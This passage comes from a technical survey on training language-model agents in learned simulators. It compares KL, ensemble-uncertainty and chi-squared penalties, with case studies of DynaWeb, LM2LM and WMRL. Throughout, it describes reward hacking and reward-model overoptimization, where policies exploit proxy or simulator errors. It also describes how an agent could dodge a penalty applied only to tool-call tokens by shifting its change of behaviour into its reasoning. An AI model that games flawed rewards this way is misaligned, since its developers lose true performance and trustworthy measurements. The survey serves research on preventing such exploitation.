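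More training data makes simple new events rarer but doesn't remove this allowance. Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem can't give a safe value of τ for them. But it explains why a reference might restrain an agent least in new situations, where a simulator is also likely to be wrong. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the exact version requires too much computation to be practical.

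Collecting the log by running the reference itself is a more direct way to make the two policies match. Ziegler and colleagues first trained a reward model on human judgments of text written by π_ref. For continuing a passage with positive sentiment, people had no preference between the policy trained with this reward model and one whose reward model also received new judgments during training. For summarizing Reddit posts, people preferred the policy with the updated reward model 71% of the time. So how far the policy is allowed to drift from π_ref can matter even when π_ref equals π_b.

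### Changes in wording and changes in action

Suppose an email agent must either archive or delete a message, and the reference deletes 2% of the time. Raising this to 98% costs

0.98 · log(0.98/0.02) + 0.02 · log(0.02/0.98) = 3.7 nats

The agent incurs this KL once per decision. If another agent keeps the reference's decisions but rewords its 200-token explanation, and each token adds 0.05 nats, the total is 10 nats. The change per token is modest, roughly equal to raising the probability of one of two equally likely words to 66%. By total KL, the agent that deletes almost everything is therefore closer to the reference than the agent that only changes the wording.

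At τ = 0.1, the penalty for the change to deletion is 0.37 in reward. If the simulator wrongly predicts that deleting will earn an extra 0.5, the predicted gain still exceeds the penalty. Raising τ to 0.15 would make the penalty larger than the predicted gain, but it would also raise the penalty for the rewording to 1.5.

Training can reword an agent's text even when the new wording earns no more reward, which an ideal optimizer wouldn't do. The same network weights control wording and decisions, so updates meant for one can alter the other. A particular style may also earn more reward. Rewording matters most when training adjusts τ to reach a target divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments, with one target set at 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens. For the email agent, 8 nats would be enough for two reversed decisions if the wording stayed fixed, but the rewording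 alone would exceed that target.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, make a related argument about reasoning models. They divide a model's output into attempts at an answer and decisions about whether to stop or try again. An attempt adds hundreds of terms to the KL sum, one per token, while they count a decision as a single term. They conclude that the penalty heavily constrains the attempts but leaves the decisions relatively free.

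The number of terms alone doesn't establish this, since a token to which both models give the same probability adds nothing, and reversing the email decision adds 3.7 nats however long the message is. Their argument is stronger when the penalty has a target or is averaged over tokens, because long passages of text then account for most of the measured divergence.

### Penalizing or restricting tool calls

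One response is to apply the KL term only to tool-call tokens, so that it would not constrain the agent's explanations. A training program can do this with a mask that selects those tokens. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* already uses a mask to apply its length discount only to reasoning tokens.

An agent that writes out its reasoning before it acts can avoid a KL penalty that applies only to tool-call tokens. Suppose the reference policy plans to delete the email in 2% of its replies and the trained policy does so in 98%. Once the plan is to delete, both models call the delete tool almost every time, so the tool-call tokens have nearly the same probabilities under both models and the measured KL is close to zero. The KL over the whole reply is about 3.7 nats, but almost all of it comes from the plan, which the penalty leaves out.

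A proper action-level KL would compare each model's probability of deleting the email, averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. That probability has no simple exact formula, and sampling gives only a rough estimate. If the reference deletes 2% of the time, 100 sampled replies have a 13% chance of containing no deletion. Exact probabilities are therefore readily available for tokens but not for the actions that affect the simulator.

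The KL over the complete text doesn't have this loophole. It can't be smaller than the KL between the resulting actions, so a tight limit on text also limits changes in action, but it restricts harmless changes in wording too. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) suggests a compromise that keeps the penalty on tokens but weights each one according to how certain the pretrained model is. The 98% preference for archiving would get a large weight, and a choice between two equally good words would get a small one. The method beat the standard penalty on addition problems. It could still fail for an agent whose reference is confidently wrong, or unsure about an action with serious consequences.

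A penalty on changes in tool use can also prevent useful changes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained one search agent in a simulator that deliberately left details out of its search results, and another with a live search engine. The simulator-trained agent went from opening about 2.5 full pages per task to 4.0, while the other dropped to 1.5. On a real search benchmark, the simulator-trained agent scored 50.3 and the other 45.6. A strong penalty would have discouraged the simulator-trained agent from opening more pages, which was the habit the simulator was designed to teach.

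*Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures divergence in the states and actions a policy visits, which is closer to measuring consequences. It compares each state-action pair's share of discounted visits, the same kind of quantity as ρ in COMBO. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, describes the penalty as a way to secure a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In the 2024 paper's five test environments, training without regularization always led to reward hacking, and the paper reports that its visit-based penalty could prevent it. For a language-model agent, though, the exact state is the complete text, so this measure would also count differences in wording unless it used a summary of the state, such as which files exist or which orders have refunds.

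A support constraint could use a similar summary to allow only the kinds of tool call that the log contains often enough in comparable situations. It would be defined directly in terms of π_b, would not penalize wording, and would let the customer-service agent offer credit every time while blocking refunds. It is hard to decide what counts as the same action in a comparable situation. A log may contain thousands of deletions of temporary files and none of a contract, so a rule that only checks for the delete command would allow both. A rule that also required an exact match with the file name and the conversation would block almost everything. Even with a sensible grouping, a series of permitted calls can lead to an unfamiliar state, as noted earlier.

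## Evidence from language models on KL and uncertainty penalties

Of the models on which researchers have tested both penalties, reward models are the closest to a learned simulator. A reward model predicts how much people would like a reply, and developers usually fit it to human judgments of which of two replies is better. A policy trained on those predictions can keep raising its predicted score while the quality of its replies falls. This is called reward-model overoptimization, and it is a form of model exploitation in a one-step task.

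### Reward-model overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled pairs of replies, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

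They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

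- Best-of-n: d · (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. β here is not a penalty weight. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps improving. Larger proxies and more labeled comparisons generally reduced overoptimization.

With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, where the gold score is 1.79 above its starting value. By 148 nats the whole gain has disappeared. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell when training passes the peak.

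Most of these experiments used no KL penalty. At a given distance from the reference, adding one to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty mainly made training settle closer to the reference, much as stopping early would. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

This evidence suggests that changing τ moves the result along the curve but doesn't improve the curve itself. That is still useful if the developer knows roughly where the peak is. The comparison of reference resets described earlier slightly weakens this conclusion, because the results there also depended on the route taken to the same theoretical optimum.

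Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference data, using an objective derived from the KL-penalized problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that policies trained with DPO and similar methods deteriorated across a wide range of KL budgets, often before training had completed one pass through the data.

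Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe a more extreme failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the reference gives a worthless reply a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds only about 0.94 nats of KL divergence but increases the expected predicted reward by 100. If extreme errors are common enough, a policy can gain unlimited predicted reward with almost no KL divergence and be no more useful than the reference. The reward models they examined did not seem to have such errors, so the argument is more a warning about future reward sources than an explanation of past failures.

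### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested an uncertainty penalty in a similar setup, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters acted as the gold standard, and in their main tests they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They compared a single proxy with several ways of combining an ensemble, two of them conservative:

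- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score that any member gives.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the mean score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

If five members score a reply 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, the worst-case score is 3. The mean is 4 and the variance is 0.8, so the uncertainty-weighted score at λ = 0.5 is 4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.6. This weighting is close to MOPO's rule, with the variance of the scores as u.

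With best-of-n sampling, the conservative scores almost eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, they always reduced overoptimization and outperformed a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty then prevented it without reducing performance. The two penalties therefore complemented each other, which fits the argument for using both in control tasks. But all members of an ensemble learned from the same labels, and the gold standard was itself a neural network, so the tests could miss errors that the proxy and the gold standard share.

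In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for errors shared by the reward models in an ensemble. They built one kind of ensemble from models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and another from models that also differed in their pretraining seed. The models in an ensemble performed similarly on ordinary test data but disagreed more once a policy had moved away from that data. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed worked better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and both worked better than a single reward model.

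Neither kind eliminated the problem, because all members shared some errors. Policies learned to format far more of their answers as lists on a task that rewarded helpfulness, and to include fewer numbers on a summarization task that rewarded factual consistency. The members all overrated these habits, so the errors could not be detected from disagreement. The uncertainty penalty failed in the same way in the three-action example when the models agreed about a₃.

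### A penalty on the squared probability ratio

An ensemble can miss a shared error, and a KL penalty can be too weak to contain one. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue for adding a chi-squared penalty, which rises much faster as an action's probability moves above its reference level. Where the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, this one averages a square:

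D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(a) · [π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1]²

This is half the Pearson divergence that appeared in the analysis of CQL. Let w be the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a). If the objective subtracts τ · D_KL, the best policy satisfies log w = (r − ν)/τ, where ν is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If it subtracts τ · (D_KL + D_χ²), the best policy satisfies

w + log w = (r − ν)/τ

As the predicted reward increases, w grows exponentially under the KL penalty but at most about linearly under the mixed penalty. With τ = 0.1 and rewards spanning 4, w can reach e⁴⁰ in the KL solution but stays below 41 in the mixed solution. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, implements the mixed penalty with a one-line change to DPO that replaces log w with w + log w.

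The three-action example shows the difference, with π_b as the reference. The KL rows use the best KL weight from the earlier table, and the last column assumes that a₃'s true value is 0.

| Penalty | Predicted reward of a₃ | π(a₁) | π(a₂) | π(a₃) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, τ = 0.7 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| KL, τ = 0.7 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| KL and chi-squared, τ = 0.1 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.68 |
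| KL and chi-squared, τ = 0.1 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 1.63 |

Doubling the predicted reward of a₃ makes the KL policy much worse but hardly affects the mixed-penalty policy. But the mixed penalty restricts the policy just as much when the prediction is right, so if a₃ were really worth 4, the policy in the third row would earn only 1.78.

The chi-squared divergence also has a direct connection to a reward model's average error. Let e(a) be the error on action a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's average error is at most

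√(1 + 2·D_χ²) · √(E_ref[e²])

where E_ref averages over the reference's actions. In the example, the mean squared error over logged actions is 0.001 × 16 = 0.016, and its square root is 0.126. For a policy that always takes a₃, the first factor is √1000 = 31.6, so the bound is 4, exactly the true error. No comparable bound holds for KL divergence and mean squared error. As a result, Huang and colleagues can guarantee that χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well, whereas the KL version may need data that cover every policy it could choose.

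Later work mostly supports the theory. *Correlated Proxies* also uses a chi-squared penalty, for similar reasons, and language-model training was one of the settings where it reduced reward hacking. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have correlation ρ under the reference policy, and each is measured in units of its standard deviation there. If a policy raises the proxy reward by g, its true reward rises by at least [g − √((1 − ρ²) · 2·D_χ²)]/ρ. With ρ = 0.8, g = 1 and D_χ² = 0.5, the guaranteed improvement is 0.5. If D_χ² rises to 2, the bound falls to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

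In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to choosing among sampled replies. They prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows, and that a version with a chi-squared penalty avoids this.

Long texts cause a practical difficulty because 1 + 2·D_χ² multiplies over tokens when they are independent, whereas KL divergence adds up. If each of 200 tokens contributes a factor of 1.05, the product is about 17,300, while the total KL is only about 5 nats. The email agent that only reworded its explanation would therefore look even further from its reference than it did under a KL penalty. Both guarantees also depend on error or correlation under the reference policy, so they provide little assurance about a simulator fitted to another policy's data.

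### From one score to many predictions

A reward model usually makes one prediction about a finished reply, while a simulator of web pages or tools makes a prediction at every step, and the agent chooses its next action based on the result. A single error, such as a false confirmation that an order has shipped, can therefore affect the rest of the episode.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes this difference precise. A policy's return is the sum over states and actions of discounted visits times reward, so it is linear in the reward function. For example, a reward error of 0.1 in a state with two discounted visits changes the return by 0.2. A wrong transition changes the visits, so its effect depends on everything the policy does afterwards.

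The paper proves that part of the theory carries over. If policy π is better than π′ in the real environment but the simulator ranks π′ higher, then some wrong reward function in the real environment also ranks π′ higher. One such function gives each state-action pair a reward equal to its visits under π′ minus its visits under π. The return of π′ minus the return of π is then a sum of squares, so π′ ranks higher. This reward function reproduces the simulator's mistake about these two policies, but not its predictions for other policies.

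The reverse isn't always possible, because if two reward functions disagree only about which action to favor, regardless of the state, no error about the next state can produce the same disagreement. The paper also notes that for a finite set of policies, under mild conditions, there is always a nontrivial imperfect reward function that never reverses the ranking of two policies. As described earlier, transition models have no such guarantee. The reward-model results therefore support the general warning about simulators, but a KL weight that is safe for single replies may not be safe for an agent that acts over many steps.

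*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict how a web page changes after an action. About 36% of the actions in the data led to a substantially different page, and a language-model judge rated about 12% of the predictions for those actions as completely wrong, or roughly 4% of all steps. If such errors were independent, a 5-step rollout would contain at least one about 20% of the time, and a 20-step rollout about 59%. The real rates are probably higher, because each prediction in the test started from a real page, while most predictions in a rollout start from a predicted page.

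### Short rollouts and real trajectories in DynaWeb

DynaWeb trains an 8-billion-parameter web agent in this simulator. A model judges from the simulated trajectory whether the agent completed the task, so both the pages and the reward can be wrong. The training objective has no KL term. It clips large changes from the previous version of the policy, but many small changes can still add up to a large change from the initial policy.

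The protection comes from the data. Rollouts last at most five steps and start from pages in the recorded trajectories, including mid-task pages. The method also replaces half of the simulated trajectories with real expert ones. As in MB2PO, mixing in recorded behavior should keep the policy closer to the logged behavior without a separate penalty.

Ding and colleagues varied both safeguards, the rollout length and the share of real trajectories in training. Success peaked when rollouts averaged four or five steps. Shorter rollouts didn't reach far enough to complete tasks, and longer ones accumulated false predictions. Agents trained only on simulated trajectories tended to do worse than the imitation-trained agent they started from. With about 40% real trajectories, success was much higher than the starting agent's, and adding more helped less. Since the real trajectories are also good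 demonstrations, some of that gain may come from further imitation rather than from preventing exploitation.

Training the simulator also helped. The agent completed 31.0% of tasks on WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, with the trained simulator, and 20.9% when Ding and colleagues used the same underlying model without that training.

DynaWeb would be a good setting for testing a KL penalty. Its starting agent and simulator both learned from NNetNav, a collection of web trajectories, so the reference policy should be fairly close to the simulator's data. As discussed in the previous section, the penalty is most likely to help when the two are close.

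### Checking the highest predictions in LM2LM

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained an agent to propose changes to how small language models are trained. Testing one proposal can require a full training run, so a frozen model, GPT-6-sol, predicts each proposal's gain using records of past experiments in its prompt. It makes one prediction per proposal, so it is closer to a reward model than to a web simulator.

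The method, LM2LM, uses no KL penalty. It clips extreme predicted rewards. At three points during training, it also carries out about 30 to 40 of the agent's proposals with the highest predicted rewards and adds the measured results to the predictor's records. These results show whether each proposal was good or overrated.

One comparison kept the original 100 records throughout. The table shows how often the predictor correctly ranked two proposals for the same task (guessing would give 0.5).

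| Predictor's records | Step 16 | Step 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Updated with results of top-rated proposals | Same records at this point | 0.61 |

The fixed predictor eventually did worse than chance on its own agent's proposals, and the gap between its predicted rewards and the real ones widened sharply after step 64. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern with a far more capable predictor. To separate the effect of the records from that of different agents, Lin and colleagues also scored one set of proposals from step 128 with both sets of records. Ranking accuracy was 0.44 with the original records and 0.61 with the updated ones.

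For one family of models, the predicted gain from changing the number of tokens per optimizer update was 0.7 to 1.25, but the real effect was about −1.46. When the records stayed fixed, the agent went from including the change in about 30% of its proposals for that family to including it in 79%. When the records were updated, the predictor began to penalize the change after seven test runs, and the share fell to 8%.

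The choice of proposals to test made a large difference. The next table gives the average real improvement on held-out tasks with conventional language models, in thousandths of a bit of prediction error per byte of text. All three versions used 200 real experiments.

| How the last 100 experiments were chosen | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Agent's top-rated proposals, during training | 17.06 |
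| Random selection from the agent's proposals, during training | 10.84 |
| Additional records, fixed before training | 14.76 |

Updating the predictor on randomly selected experiments did worse than not updating it at all. One of these experiments improved its own task, so the predictor began to rate the same change highly on other tasks, where it did harm. By step 96 the change appeared in 53% of the agent's proposals for held-out tasks in one family of models. Because one record had so much influence, part of the gap between the methods may be luck. The case also shows that real data can introduce exploitable errors as well as remove them.

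### Measured error as a weight in WMRL

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents to write machine-learning code for data-science competitions. Of these systems, their method, WMRL, comes closest to combining the two approaches. It uses a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 and also adjusts training according to the simulator's measured error.

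The simulator is a frozen copy of the agent's starting model, which reads the code and predicts the result of running it. The agent makes several attempts at each task, which form a group. WMRL actually runs the code for about 10% of the groups and uses the results in two ways:

1. It fits an increasing function from predicted scores to real scores, and applies that function to all the predictions.
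2. It gives the groups with real scores a weight of 1 + (current squared error)/(squared error at the end of a warm-up period). The weight has a ceiling of 4, and simulated groups always have a weight of 1.

Unlike MOPO, the second step uses uncertainty without deducting reward from uncertain actions. When the simulator becomes less accurate overall, the whole batch relies more on real results. Yang and colleagues say that with a very poor simulator the method falls back towards ordinary training on real results, but the ceiling limits this. With one real group and seven simulated ones, the real group has 22% of the weight when the error is at its warm-up level and at most 36% however large the error becomes.

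The first step can't reverse a ranking, because the function never decreases. Suppose the three actions have predicted rewards of 1, 2 and 4 and true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, with equally many real results for each. The best nondecreasing fit gives all three a score of 1, which removes the incentive to choose a₃ but doesn't show that a₂ is best. The convergence proof assumes that the simulator's average prediction rises with the true score, which rules out this case and the other systematic reversals that exploitation depends on.

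The results were still strong. The table shows the 9-billion-parameter agent's average leaderboard percentile in competitions it had not trained on.

| Training | Percentile | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | – |
| Simulator only | 16.1 | 330 |
| Real execution only | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Simulator and real results, no corrections | 16.8 | – |
| WMRL | 21.6 | 349 |

All the trained agents used the same settings, so the simulator-only agent presumably had the KL penalty too. That agent improved a good deal but did not match training on real results. The penalty's contribution can't be determined without a run at a KL weight of zero.

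Yang and colleagues tested their two corrections separately, with two sizes of agent on two benchmarks. Adjusting the scores, which targets systematic error, added 2.2 to 2.8 percentile points, while adjusting the weights, which targets noise, added 0.9 to 1.7. The larger gain from adjusting the scores is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' warning that errors that survive averaging are the harder problem.

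### No equal comparison yet

*Qwen-AgentWorld* puts more emphasis on making the simulator accurate. After two earlier training stages, the simulator is trained with reinforcement learning, with its predictions graded by fixed rules and by another model. This leaves fewer errors for the agent to exploit. The search experiment described earlier compared agents trained in simulated and real environments, so it can't show what a penalty on the agent would have added.

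| System | KL penalty | Other safeguards | What the ablations varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaWeb | None in the objective | Rollouts of up to 5 steps, 50% expert trajectories | Rollout length, share of real data, simulator training |
| LM2LM | None | Clipped rewards, real tests of top-rated proposals | Whether and how to update the records |
| WMRL | Weight of 0.04 | Real execution of about 10% of groups, corrected scores and weights | The two corrections |

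None of these experiments compares a KL penalty with an uncertainty penalty using the same simulator, starting agent and amount of real data, and equal effort in tuning the two weights. The ablations offer the most support for a continuing supply of real results, which neither penalty provides. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiment also supports this, but an offline learner by definition can't collect such results.

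### An uncertainty estimate for text

An uncertainty penalty needs a value of u for each predicted page or tool response. The easiest measure to compute is the improbability of the simulator's own tokens, since the simulator already assigns them probabilities. But Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, point out that real observations contain identifiers, product names and random strings that a model can't predict. A random code of eight hexadecimal digits adds 22 nats even if the simulator is perfect, so this measure would penalize harmless randomness, as MOPO's does. A better measure might be disagreement among several simulators about facts that matter to the task, such as whether a refund went through. Running five simulators would take about five times as much compute, plus a model to compare their answers, and DynaWeb's simulator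 already has about 120 billion parameters. Sampling one simulator five times avoids training the others but misses any mistake it makes consistently. A developer could also use real results to train a separate model to predict the simulator's error. This is the most direct approach, but each result can take a long time to obtain. WMRL allows up to 20 minutes on a GPU for each piece of code, and one of LM2LM's larger experiments takes about 45 GPU-hours.
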